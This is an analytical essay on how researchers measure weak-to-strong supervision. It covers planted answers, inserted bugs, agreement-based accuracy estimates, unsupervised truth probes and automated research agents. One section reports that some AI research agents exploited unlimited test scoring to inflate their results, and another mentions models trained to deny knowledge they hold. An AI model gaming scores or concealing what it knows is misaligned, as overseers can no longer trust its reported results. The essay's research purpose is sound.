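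The floor was 0.53, the score of probes trained on Bob's wrong answers. The ceiling was 0.87, the score of probes trained on correct labels with Alice in the prompt. The best method scored 0.79, so it recovered about three quarters of the gap between them. When the test questions weren't harder than the training questions, the best method recovered 89% of the gap.

Because the researchers had the correct answers, they could also train probes on correct labels in Bob's prompts. These probes reached 0.862, almost the same as the 0.867 in Alice's, so the models still carried the information needed to answer correctly even when they answered falsely. This makes the ceiling more convincing than usual, though a more complex probe might recover more of this information.

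The PGR on a single dataset can be meaningless when the gap between floor and ceiling is small. For questions about capital cities, the floor was 0.89 and the ceiling 0.93, and the method that did best overall had a PGR of −103%, though it scored only about 0.04 below the floor. For questions about who wrote particular books, the floor and ceiling both rounded to 0.64, and the methods' PGRs ranged from 538% to −2,380%. Mallen and colleagues averaged the AUROC scores before calculating the overall PGRs, which kept these extreme values from dominating the overall results.

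One reason given for using questions with known answers is that experiments aren't practical where experts really struggle, because there would be no ground truth to measure progress against. The blog posts are a counterexample, since people did barely better than chance on them and the answer key was still available. But no record exists of whether an ordinary model is being honest, so planting a known answer is one of the few ways to test for honesty.

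### Bugs inserted on purpose

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used planted errors to test models that review code. Contractors edited programs written by ChatGPT to add subtle bugs and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They also had to check that an existing AI reviewer missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, although the researchers didn't strictly enforce this.

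The AI reviewers caught substantially more of these bugs than human contractors. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent around 50 minutes on each program. People who compared the reviews without knowing who had written them preferred the AI's more than 80% of the time.

The ceiling for catching inserted bugs is 100%, because each one is known to exist and someone has explained it. But a reviewer that flagged every line would also reach 100%, without being useful. The AI reviewers reported more imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than the human ones, and their longer reviews contained more real bugs and more false alarms. People had to judge whether any other complaint was justified, because the list covers only the inserted bugs. Measuring both missed bugs and false alarms without human judgement would require programs in which every real bug is known.

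McAleese and colleagues also tested the reviewers on natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made and a person had already noticed. On these, people preferred the AI's reviews 63% of the time, a much smaller advantage than on inserted bugs.

How the researchers chose the bugs probably explains some of the difference. The natural bugs were typically easier for people to spot, since someone had already spotted each of them. The inserted bugs were harder to spot and more severe on average. Neither set represents the natural bugs that nobody notices, which matter most for supervising models that are better than people.

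### Whether these tasks resemble judgements of honesty and safety

A sceptic can object that tasks whose answers can be calculated or looked up are unusual. It is hard to judge whether a model is hiding something, or whether a plan is safe, largely because the answer cannot be found in either of these ways. A method could therefore do very well on every task that can be scored without human judgement and fail on the tasks that researchers care about.

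The results so far give this objection some support. The PGRs that Burns and colleagues measured differed greatly between language tasks, chess and human preferences, so there is little reason to expect PGRs for honesty or safety to match those for any one of these tasks. ICM's failure on the sun poems raises a similar concern. A model may more readily sort responses by whether they sound honest than by whether they are honest, and nothing in ICM would correct this.

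Pretraining may also make knowledge easier to elicit in today's tests than in future models. Burns and colleagues point out that their models had probably seen many of the test questions in some form during pretraining, whereas a future model may have abilities that no text describes. They checked for this effect using image models that had learned from pictures without labels. These students still did significantly better than their weaker supervisor, so eliciting knowledge doesn't always depend on having seen the answers. But recognising objects in pictures is very different from judging whether a plan is safe.

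Planted cases answer part of the objection because researchers can choose the property they plant. The quirky models give answers that contradict what they know. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) came closer to deliberate concealment in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. One of their models behaved as if it knew that the user was a woman, but denied knowing this when asked. The most effective way to uncover such secrets was to write the beginning of the model's reply and let it continue.

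But the way researchers plant a property can affect the result. Mallen and colleagues normally trained only a small set of added weights. When they trained all the weights, one type of probe recovered 57% of the gap instead of 68%. On one base model, wording the questions in many different ways lowered the average PGR across methods from 63% to 41%, almost entirely because methods that used no labels did worse. A naturally dishonest model might differ from a quirky one in much larger ways. Its falsehoods might not follow a simple rule, and it might have learned them over a long period of training.

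Planted cases make the subject of the test more relevant, but the planted behaviour may not resemble the natural kind. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that their inserted bugs are quite different from the errors models naturally make. Planted cases are most useful for comparing methods and for finding methods that fail even under favourable conditions. Closing a high fraction of the gap on planted cases is weaker evidence, and researchers should repeat the test on natural cases where they can find them.

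They also looked for natural errors that people had missed. An AI reviewer examined ChatGPT training responses that a contractor had rated "flawless", and other contractors then checked the responses it had flagged. In 24% of these cases, they agreed that it had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second contractor rated "flawless" responses again without the AI's help, only 6% received a similarly low rating. Finding natural errors is much closer to the target task than finding inserted bugs, but people had to judge which problems were real, and the AI reviewer may have persuaded them of some that weren't.

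## Estimating the fraction without correct answers

For many target tasks, researchers have no answer key and no way to create one. They can still collect the models' answers to as many questions as they like and measure how often the models agree with each other, contradict themselves or express confidence. These measurements can put limits on some scores, but estimating the gap fraction requires further assumptions, several of which are likely to fail when a student has learned from its supervisor.

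### Disagreements between student and supervisor

On a two-answer task, a student can only outscore its supervisor on the questions where they disagree, and on each of those exactly one of them is right. Suppose they disagree on a share d of the questions, and the student is right on a share p of these disagreements. The student then gains dp and loses d(1 − p), so

student accuracy − supervisor accuracy = d(2p − 1)

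If d = 20% and p = 75%, the student alone is right on 15% of the questions and the supervisor alone is right on 5%, so the gain is 10 points.

Estimating p requires correct answers but measuring d does not, so experts need to judge only the disagreements. If they judge 100 disagreements chosen at random, the standard error of p is √(0.75 × 0.25/100), or 4.3 percentage points. Multiplying by 2d gives a standard error of 1.7 points for the gain, so its 95% interval is about 6.6 to 13.4 points. Experts would have to label about 630 questions chosen at random from the full set to get the same precision.

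The same identity gives the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling model. If they disagree on 30% of the questions and the ceiling model is right on five sixths of those, the gap is 20 points and the gap fraction is 0.5.

The experts' mistakes also affect the estimate. If the experts pick the wrong side in a random 20% of disagreements, they will measure p as 65% instead of 75%, and the gain as 6 points instead of 10. As with errors in an answer key, random mistakes can cancel out of the fraction, but mistakes that the experts share with the supervisor don't.

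If nobody can judge the disagreements, d still limits the gain to between −20 and +20 points in this example. The limit is most useful when d is small, because a student that disagrees with its supervisor on only 2% of questions can't be more than two points better. But disagreement rates don't limit the PGR, because the gap in the denominator could be anything from −30 to +30 points, including almost zero.

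(With more than two possible answers, both models can be wrong when they disagree. The limit on the gain still holds, but the identity doesn't.)

### Estimating accuracy from agreement among three systems

If three systems make their mistakes independently, their agreement rates are enough to work out how accurate each one is. Two systems with accuracies a₁ and a₂ agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on a share a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) of the questions. Let m₁₂ be twice this agreement rate minus 1. Then

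m₁₂ = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1)

The other two pairs give similar equations. Multiplying two of them and dividing by the third leaves only one unknown:

(2a₁ − 1)² = m₁₂m₁₃/m₂₃

Suppose a supervisor and a student agree on 62% of questions, the supervisor and a ceiling model on 66%, and the student and the ceiling model on 74%. The values of m are 0.24, 0.32 and 0.48, in that order. For the supervisor, the formula gives 0.24 × 0.32/0.48 = 0.16, whose square root is 0.4, so its accuracy is 70%. The same calculation gives accuracies of 80% for the student and 90% for the ceiling model, so the gap fraction is 0.5.

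This estimate needs three assumptions. The systems' errors must be independent once the correct answer is fixed. Each system must be wrong equally often whether the correct answer is yes or no. The systems must also be better than chance, because the square root could also be −0.4, which would make the supervisor right only 30% of the time.

Older methods relax the requirement of balance. Dawid and Skene's 1979 method estimates separate error rates for each correct answer. It starts with a guess at the answers, estimates each system's error rates from that guess, uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats. *Evaluating Classifiers Without Expert Labels* (2012) applies this kind of procedure to AI classifiers and still assumes that they are independent. Hui and Walter (1980) showed that two medical tests are enough if doctors use both in two populations with different rates of the disease.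 According to *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (2017), a method of this type assumes that each test is equally accurate in every population and that the tests err independently given the patient's true condition.

According to the same work, Platanios and colleagues treated the problem as an optimisation, looking for error rates that fit the observed agreement rates. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) accepts their general equations but argues that their solution for independent classifiers is logically inconsistent. It also objects that an agreement rate reduces the full pattern of answers to a single number, which is not enough to recover every quantity of interest.

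The more serious problem for weak-to-strong experiments is that the student's errors may not be independent of the supervisor's, because the student learns from the supervisor's labels. Suppose the student copies some of the supervisor's errors, so that both are wrong on 11% of the questions instead of 6%. Their accuracies are still 70% and 80%, but they now agree on 72% of the questions and m₁₂ rises to 0.44. The formula treats the extra agreement as evidence of accuracy, so it overestimates the accuracy of both. It also underestimates the ceiling model's accuracy, because that model agrees with the other two less often than their inflated estimates would imply.

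Copying isn't even necessary. In the earlier example where all three models made more mistakes on hard questions, a flawed key moved the fraction only from 0.50 to 0.54. The agreement formula does much worse with the same models:

| True accuracies 70%, 80% and 90% | m₁₂ | m₁₃ | m₂₃ | Estimated accuracies | Estimated fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 70%, 80%, 90% | 0.5 |
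| Student copies some of the supervisor's errors | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 77%, 91%, 80% | 5.5 |
| All three err more on hard questions | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 75%, 86%, 86% | 1.0 |

A researcher who saw a fraction of 5.5 would suspect a mistake, but 1.0 looks like a success. Three agreement rates determine three accuracies exactly, so they can't also be used to test the assumptions. With a fourth system, the researcher can check whether m₁₂m₃₄ equals m₁₃m₂₄, as independence requires. But four systems that have all learned the same misconception can still pass this check, and the formula then estimates how closely each one follows the misconception instead of its accuracy.

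*Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) is more encouraging. It uses models that estimate each question's difficulty as well as each annotator's ability, which addresses the problem in the last row. On all but one dataset, the ability estimates correlated strongly with those from the same models fitted to correct labels. The difficulty estimates were less accurate. This is good evidence that the approach can rank annotators, but it is less relevant to a student and supervisor, since annotators don't normally train on each other's labels.

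### Using contradictions to cap accuracy

Sometimes a model's answers can't all be right. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup should give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it gives a lower number, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, although nobody knows which. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) generalize this test by choosing a rule that correct answers must satisfy and searching for inputs on which the model's answers violate it.

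Suppose a researcher puts yes-or-no questions into pairs, using each question once, and the student's answers contradict each other in 12% of the pairs. Each contradiction means at least one of the two answers is wrong, so at least 6% of all the answers are wrong and the student's accuracy is at most 94%. This calculation fails if questions appear in more than one pair, because a single wrong answer could cause many contradictions.

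This cap and the disagreement rate together can limit the gap fraction when its ceiling is a perfect score. If the student scores at most 94% and disagrees with its supervisor on 20% of the questions, the fraction is highest when the student scores 94% and the supervisor 74%. The student has therefore closed at most 20/26, or 77%, of the gap to a perfect score. Calculating this limit requires no correct answers and no assumption that errors are independent. The limit does not apply to a fraction with a lower ceiling, such as the score of a model trained on correct labels.

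Fluri and colleagues tested their approach on chess, which programs already play far better than people. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program, scores each position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Playing the only legal move shouldn't change the score, and neither should rotating a board that has no pawns and no castling. In 200,000 such positions, rotating the board changed the score by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.25 in 0.6%. In one game, the program gave Black a 68% chance of winning, then 0% after Black played the move it had recommended.

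These figures show how much a failure rate can depend on how large a change counts as a contradiction. The rate also depends on how researchers find the examples. A search designed to look for inconsistent positions found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling. Such a search is useful for finding errors, but a cap on accuracy should come from a random sample of the questions the researcher cares about.

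Stronger chess programs were more consistent, but letting the program search eight times as many positions reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. A consistent model may also still be wrong. A model that gave the opposite of the correct answer to every yes-or-no question would never contradict itself on a question and its negation. Internal Coherence Maximization already removes contradictions as it searches for labels, so their absence is only weak evidence that the labels are correct.

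### Confidence and the limits of estimation

A model's own confidence may also provide an estimate of its accuracy. If a model is right on 80% of the answers it gives a probability of 80%, and similarly at other levels, its average confidence equals its accuracy. Models that have this property on familiar questions often lose it on unfamiliar ones.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, propose a correction called average thresholded confidence (ATC). It uses a labelled test task and unlabelled questions from the target task:

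1. Measure the model's accuracy on the test task. Suppose it is 80%.
2. Find the confidence threshold that 80% of its answers on the test task exceed.
3. Count how many of its answers on the target task exceed the same threshold. If 65% do, the estimated accuracy is 65%.

The researchers compared ATC with other methods, mostly on image classifiers. One alternative trains the same model twice with different random settings and estimates the error rate as how often the two copies disagree. On a two-answer task with equally accurate copies, this estimate is correct only when they share exactly half their errors. The table gives the average error of each method's accuracy estimate, in percentage points, after the researchers adjusted the models' confidence using the labelled data.

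| Target data | Average confidence | Disagreement between copies | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, images collected differently | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Entity-13, kinds of object seen in training | 10.9 | 10.7 | 4.2 |
| Entity-13, new kinds of object | 21.6 | 20.6 | 6.6 |
| Nonliving-26, kinds of object seen in training | 16.1 | 16.6 | 10.3 |
| Nonliving-26, new kinds of object | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

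In the rows with new kinds of object, the categories stayed the same but their members changed, as if a model had learned "dog" from some breeds and was then tested on others. All three methods got worse. This is worrying for target tasks, which may contain kinds of question that nobody has been able to label.

Garg and colleagues also prove that no method can work in general. Even with complete knowledge of the test task and unlimited unlabelled questions from the target task, researchers could identify an arbitrary model's accuracy only if their assumptions also determined how the correct answers relate to the questions. For example, suppose each question has two possible answers, and compare two cases with the same questions and the same model, but with every correct answer reversed. A model that is right 80% of the time in one case is right 20% of the time in the other, yet any method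 that uses only the questions and the model's outputs must give the same estimate in both.

So ATC depends on confidence and correctness being related in a similar way on both tasks. This assumption can be reasonable when the target task is only a slightly altered version of the test task. But training on weak labels could make it false, because the student learns from a supervisor whose mistakes on the target task may be different and just as confident.

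Small errors in the estimated accuracies can also cause large errors in the gap fraction. Suppose the true accuracies are 70% for the supervisor, 80% for the student and 90% for the ceiling model, which gives a true fraction of 0.50. If the estimate is correct for the supervisor, three points too high for the student and three points too low for the ceiling model, the estimated fraction is 13/17, or 0.76. If the two errors are reversed, it is 7/23, or 0.30. Errors that are the same for all three models cancel, but a researcher without correct answers can't check whether the errors are equal.

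### Searching for correct answers inside a model

If a researcher could extract what a model knows without using any labels, the result could serve as an answer key. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method from 2022, tries to do this by looking for something in a model's internal activations that behaves like truth. For each question, such as "Are cats mammals?", the researcher gives the model one text ending in "Yes" and one ending in "No". A probe turns the activations for each text into a probability, p⁺ for the first and p⁻ for the second. Training then minimises

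(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is small when one of them is close to 0, which rules out a probe that gives 50% to everything.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, show that properties other than truth can also minimize this loss. Take any property that divides the questions into two groups, such as whether they mention an animal. Let p⁺ be 1 and p⁻ be 0 for one group, and the reverse for the other. Both terms of the loss are then zero for every question, so this probe has the same loss as a perfect truth probe. They also prove that one can change any probe to give any other set of answers without changing its loss. The proofs don't show that training will find such probes, so the researchers also tested whether it does.

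In their first experiment, the researchers gave a 70-billion-parameter model film reviews and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The task was to tell positive reviews from negative ones. CCS and two standard methods for finding groups in unlabelled data had scored well without the added words, but with them, all three fell to chance. The two standard methods and many of the CCS probes instead separated prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed".

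They then replaced the random words with the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the reviews' sentiment. In a subtler version, the prompt explained that Alice always gives the wrong answer about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half the CCS probes predicted her answers on companies while doing well on other topics. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that when Alice's opinion was stated, the probes may have only detected whether the prompt repeated the same word, "positive" or "negative".

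CCS could be defended if a model contained only a few features that behave like truth, because researchers could then find them all and pick the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there are so few. A model predicts internet text better if it represents what many different groups believe, and each set of beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. I find their argument more convincing because the same problem arises with agreement among several systems, where a shared misconception fits the equations as well as the correct answers do.

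They also found that CCS and principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the differences between the paired activations vary most, agreed more often than independent methods with the same accuracies would. The two methods work on different principles but still make many of the same mistakes, so it is risky to treat several such methods as independent systems.

### Three harder tests of unsupervised methods

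The random words were artificial, so it was unclear how often unsupervised methods would fail on more ordinary data. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 models of 8 and 70 billion parameters in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026). They argue that earlier tests were too easy because truth was the most prominent feature of the data, there were about as many true examples as false ones, and every question had a definite answer.

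The methods without labels included CCS, PCA and bootstrapping. In bootstrapping, a model labels some examples and then receives them, with its own labels, as worked examples in the next round. The researchers also tested a probe trained on correct labels for the easy task of comparing the sizes of numbers. The floors included random probes and prompts with no examples. For the ceilings, the researchers trained probes on correct labels and gave the model correctly labelled examples in its prompt.

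For the first challenge, they added distracting features to pairs of solutions to school maths problems. When the prompt mentioned that a professor agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. They think the professor's opinion lowered accuracy the most because it was the most prominent feature to the model.

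They also used data in which the distraction occurred naturally. LIAR is a set of political statements labelled as correct or incorrect, which the researchers could also label by political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was correct, almost every method produced labels that matched political leaning better than correctness. When the prompt asked whether a comment in Civil Comments, a set of comments from news sites, was sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapping produced labels that matched toxicity about as well as, or better than, sexual explicitness.

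The second challenge was to learn from unbalanced data, as one would expect when looking for rare misbehaviour. The examples were sequences of ten computer commands, some of which secretly downloaded and ran a malicious program. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only the probe trained on comparing numbers got an AUROC above 0.75. It reached 0.87 with the larger model but only 0.67 with the smaller one. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a summary of the work, adds that the methods did poorly even on balanced data, partly because of distracting features such as answer length.

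On maths solutions, CCS and PCA did at least as well when all the training solutions were wrong as when half were, but much worse when all were right. Canavan and colleagues had expected both kinds of imbalance to cause trouble and call the first result surprising.

The third challenge mixed maths solutions with political claims that have no correct answer, such as claims about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give extreme scores to the maths solutions and intermediate ones to the political claims. To measure this, the researchers defined

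relative confidence = ½ × (variance of the maths scores) / (variance of an equal mix of all the scores)

Relative confidence is 50% if the political and maths scores have the same distribution, and approaches 100% if the political scores cluster around the middle of the maths scores. Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on maths, but no method without full labels reached a relative confidence of 60%. Bootstrapping ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct. The ceiling methods had an extra advantage in this test because their training data marked which claims had no correct answer.

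Canavan and colleagues then tried two remedies. The first, ensembling, combines the scores of 128 or 256 probes in the hope that some of them track the truth. The second mixes unsupervised methods with labels from the easy task, for example by training one probe on both the CCS objective and the easy labels. They also combined the two by giving more weight to probes that did well on the easy task. Ensembles of PCA probes avoided the political distraction on LIAR but not toxicity on Civil Comments. Some variants did better than the older methods on some datasets, but none did well on all three challenges.

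The study didn't include fine-tuning or weak-to-strong training, and the researchers admit that mixing maths with politics is unrealistic. It is still strong evidence against using any of these methods to produce an answer key for a target task. On LIAR, most of the keys would have given a model a higher score for recognising political leaning. A student that became better at judging facts could have scored lower, and nothing in the data would have revealed the problem.

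### Labels in methods that claim not to use them

An unsupervised probe divides statements into two groups but doesn't identify which group is true, so tests of these probes usually use labels to decide. Farquhar and colleagues follow the original CCS work in choosing whichever direction gives an accuracy above 50%. Canavan and colleagues choose the direction with the higher AUROC, so a probe that would have scored 0.3 scores 0.7. They also chose which layer of the model to read by how well CCS did on the unmodified maths problems. Choosing the direction and layer this way favours the methods, which makes the failures above more convincing.

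Choosing a direction uses only one bit of information, but the wrong choice turns an accuracy of 80% into 20%. Always reporting the better direction also raises the score expected from chance. A probe that guesses at random on 100 questions will then score about 54% on average instead of 50%.

A researcher could choose the direction on a target task using a few easy questions with known answers. This assumes the direction is the same for the hard questions. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) reports a case where a similar assumption fails. In a small language model, a direction fitted on affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, so it usually ranked false negated statements above true ones.

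Deciding when to stop an unsupervised method can also require labels. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce Internal Coherence Maximization on chat responses. The accuracy of its labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the method had labelled all 256 examples. They argue that reporting the 75% would be unfair, because an unsupervised method can't be assumed to have good enough labels to choose when to stop.

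They also found that simpler methods, such as bootstrapping, closed most of the gap on the same kinds of dataset, and concluded that this is "not a very high bar". When they used the much larger sets of correct labels available for two of the tasks, the ceiling rose by about 10 points, while most of the simple methods didn't improve. After a 10-point rise, a method that had matched a ceiling 30 points above the floor would close only 75% of the gap.

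### Which methods give a number and which give a bound

| Method | What it gives | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Experts judge a sample of disagreements | A number for the gain, and for the fraction if they also judge the ceiling model's disagreements | The experts are right, or their errors are random and equally common in both comparisons |
| Disagreement rate alone | A bound on the gain | The questions are a fair sample of the target task |
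| Agreement among three systems | A number for the fraction | Errors are independent and balanced, and every system beats chance |
| Contradictions | An upper bound on accuracy | The rule holds for the correct answers, and each question is in only one pair |
| Confidence threshold | A number for each accuracy, and so for the fraction | Confidence and correctness are related in the same way on the test and target tasks |
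| Unsupervised labels used as an answer key | A number for the fraction | The method has found the truth and not another prominent feature |

The first method is best whenever experts can reliably judge at least some of the disagreements. If they can't, the two bounds are the only results in the table that don't depend on how the models' errors relate to each other or to the truth.

A researcher who still wants a number can first try the agreement formula on a task with an answer key, using the same supervisor, student and ceiling model. If the formula gives 1.0 and the answer key gives 0.5, the researcher shouldn't use the formula on the target task. A close match is weaker evidence, because the models may share more errors on questions that nobody can check.

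## Applying a measured fraction to a task that cannot be scored

When researchers can't score the target task, they can measure a gap fraction on a test task and assume that the method would do about as well on the target. For example, if a method closes 80% of the gap when a small model supervises a large one on science questions, they might expect it to close about 80% when people supervise a system more capable than themselves. This inference needs four premises:

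1. The researchers chose and tuned the method without correct answers, since the target task has none.
2. The student copies the target supervisor's mistakes about as readily as it copied the test supervisor's.
3. The strong model's knowledge of the target task is about as easy to elicit.
4. The ceiling means the same thing on both tasks.

The fraction can change considerably between tasks, as in this invented example. Suppose the test supervisor scores 70%. The student gains 15 points by correcting half of the supervisor's mistakes and loses 5 by missing questions the supervisor got right, so it scores 80%. With a ceiling of 90%, the PGR is 0.5. If the supervisor's mistakes on the target task are easier to copy, the student might gain only 8 points from correcting them. With the other numbers unchanged, it would score 73%, for a PGR of 0.15.

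The fraction can also stay the same while the result gets worse. Suppose the strong model's knowledge of the target task is so hard to elicit that even correct labels raise its score only to 80%, and weak labels raise it to 75%. The PGR is still 0.5, but much of the model's knowledge goes unused with either set of labels.

### Stopping training with correct answers

Researchers can measure how much access to correct answers raises the PGR by deliberately using those answers. Burns and colleagues did this by using the correct test labels to choose when to stop training. Compared with training to the end, this raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks but only about 5 on reward models. Students much larger than their supervisors often started getting worse well before they had seen every training example once.

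Five points matter on reward models, where plain training recovered only about 10% of the gap. On the language tasks, a researcher without correct labels could have had some of the 15 points anyway by stopping according to the weak labels. This was worth about 5 points, so the correct answers contributed the other 10. (Part of that is luck, because the best of many noisy accuracy readings is usually a little too high.)

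Some methods benefit more from the correct answers than others. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, using correct labels instead of weak ones to decide when to stop training added about 15 points with plain training but only about 5 with the confidence loss. If researchers compared the two methods at the stopping points chosen with correct labels, they would underestimate the confidence loss's advantage on a task without answers by about 10 points.

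Researchers make many other decisions of this kind, such as which training settings to use and which ideas to drop. Burns and colleagues held out about half of the language datasets, and their results on the held-out half show that choices made on some language questions with two possible answers work on others. For chess and human preferences, they held out only GPT-4, which gives less protection against choices that happened to suit those tasks.

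### Nine agents with unlimited scoring

In Anthropic's April 2026 study of automated research, the correct answers had far more influence on the method. Wen and colleagues used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion parameters, as the weak supervisor and Qwen3-4B-Base, with 4 billion, as the student. The gap between these models is large, and both are small enough to fine-tune in less than two hours. The study had three tasks, each with two possible answers and two sets of test questions:

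| Task | Source of training and matched test questions | Source of shifted test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two chat replies people prefer | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 |
| Whether a maths solution is right | DAPO-Math-17K | AIME 2024 and 2025 |
| Whether a program is right | Easy to medium TACO problems | Medium-hard to very hard TACO problems |

The human result on the chat task, a PGR of 0.23, was the best score among four earlier methods. One method trained the student on all the weak labels, and another trained it only on the labels the supervisor was confident about. A third had the student label the data itself, and the fourth trained the student to write critiques that would help the supervisor.

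Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked on the same task. Each had its own workspace and a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as reweighting the training data, and they shared findings and code. They reached 0.97 after 800 agent-hours, at a cost of about $18,000. According to Anthropic, agents without different starting directions soon settled on similar ideas and reached almost three times the human result.

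The agents could have their predictions scored without limit, and some exploited the scoring to raise their PGR without finding a better method. Anthropic disqualified the cases it detected. But even when agents did not exploit it, unlimited scoring broke the premise that the method was developed without correct answers, because every score contains information about them. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test set had effectively become a validation set, meaning data used to choose between methods. The 0.97 therefore shows that agents can find a method that does very well on these chat datasets when they get constant feedback, which a target task would not provide.

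### Transfer to mathematics and code

To see whether the methods worked elsewhere, Wen and colleagues applied two of them to the maths and code tasks. They could tune settings but not add or remove parts of a method. The best chat method reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code. The second reached 0.75 on maths but reduced performance on code.

The 0.94 is good evidence that the best method worked beyond chat data. The 0.47 on code was about double the best human-tuned result, so the method was still the better choice there. But a researcher who expected a PGR of 0.97 on code would have overestimated the result by half the gap.

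Wen and colleagues attribute the second method's failure on code to its heavy reliance on the student's predictions before training, which were much weaker on code than on maths. Anyone with correct answers could have checked those predictions first and anticipated the failure, but the same weakness would be hard to notice on a target task. Tuning the settings also requires some measure of success, so even these transfers may have had help that would not be available on a target task.

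On maths and code, the shifted test questions failed to catch some methods that exploited patterns in a particular dataset, because those methods also did well on the shifted questions. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing on entirely new datasets instead of relying on harder questions or a second source for the same task.

### The trial on Claude Sonnet 4

The least successful transfer was to Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model. Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' methods with Anthropic's production training system, on a dataset of preferences about helpfulness. The method corrects weak labels before the student learns from them:

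1. Ask the untrained strong model which of two replies is better, using several prompts and both orders of the replies, and record how strongly it favours one.
2. Estimate how reliable the supervisor's label is on each example, using signs such as its confidence and whether the strong model agrees.
3. Combine the label and the strong model's preference into a probability that each reply is better.
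4. Train the student on these probabilities, then use the student's predictions to improve them, and repeat once.

Suppose the supervisor prefers reply A and is right 70% of the time on examples like this one. If the strong model gives A only a 20% chance of being better, the combined probability is

(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 37%

so the corrected label favours B. If the strong model gives A a 45% chance, the combined probability is 66% and A stays the preferred reply. The method can therefore correct many labels only if the strong model has clear preferences before training.

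On Sonnet 4's data, those preferences were too weak to correct much. The best version improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The researchers suspect that they elicited the preferences badly, because they asked the model to answer only "A" or "B" without letting it reason first.

The 0.5 is a gain in points, not a PGR, so it can't be compared directly with 0.97. If the gain started from the bottom of the gap, the method closed 25% of the gap if it was 2 points wide, or 2.5% if it was 20 points wide. The result is also noisy enough that the true gain could have been zero.

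The trial also didn't test the method that scored 0.97. Anthropic's summary describes the method used on Sonnet 4 as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues list it with a PGR of 0.78 on chat. So the trial shows that a method with a high PGR on small models can fail on a larger one, but not how the 0.97 method would have performed there.

### Later studies of automated search

No one seems to have independently replicated the 0.97 yet, although the code and datasets are public. The closest follow-up is the search for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, which shares two authors with the April study but involved no weak supervisor. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* how well the search's methods held up in further tests.

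This study had better protection against overfitting because one benchmark for each behaviour was hidden from the agents. The top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten behaviours. The improvement also held when Chen and colleagues applied the selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. This is good evidence that automated search can find real improvements when it has several benchmarks, but it doesn't show that the size of a gap fraction carries over.

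*Beneath the Diff* (2026) is less encouraging about the size of measured gains. It studied loops in which AI agents repeatedly change code to try to improve a score. On four tasks, only 38% to 49% of the gain measured inside a standard loop remained on a held-out evaluation. If the same proportion of the agents' rise in PGR from 0.23 to 0.97 were real, the PGR would be between 0.51 and 0.59. This is only a rough guide, because the tasks were different and the best chat method did much better than this on maths.

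### Copying human mistakes

Even a method developed without any correct answers might do worse on the target task, where the supervisors are people. Burns and colleagues point out that their student models had no reason to be good at imitating small language models. A future model trained on a lot of human text will probably be very good at predicting what a person would say. If people train it on labels that contain human mistakes, it may learn to give the answer a person would give instead of its own best answer.

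Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied their supervisors' errors less than smaller ones did, even though training rewarded them for matching the labels. This seemingly reassuring trend could be specific to models supervising models. A larger model may find a small model's odd mistakes harder to learn but human mistakes easier, so the trend could reverse on the target task.

The effect could be large, since the PGR fell almost to zero when Burns and colleagues made weak labels trivial to copy. Goel and colleagues also found smaller gains where models shared more errors. A future model may therefore gain less from human supervision if it has learned to share more of people's misconceptions.

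Researchers can test this premise by using people as the weak supervisors on tasks with reliable answer keys. Burns and colleagues suggest checking whether the results look similar when eight- or nine-year-old children supervise the strongest models. Researchers could also use the blog posts from the earlier test of author gender, where adults did only slightly better than chance. If student models close much less of the gap with human labels than with equally accurate labels from a small model, researchers should expect less from human supervision on other tasks.

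### Knowledge that pretraining made easy to use

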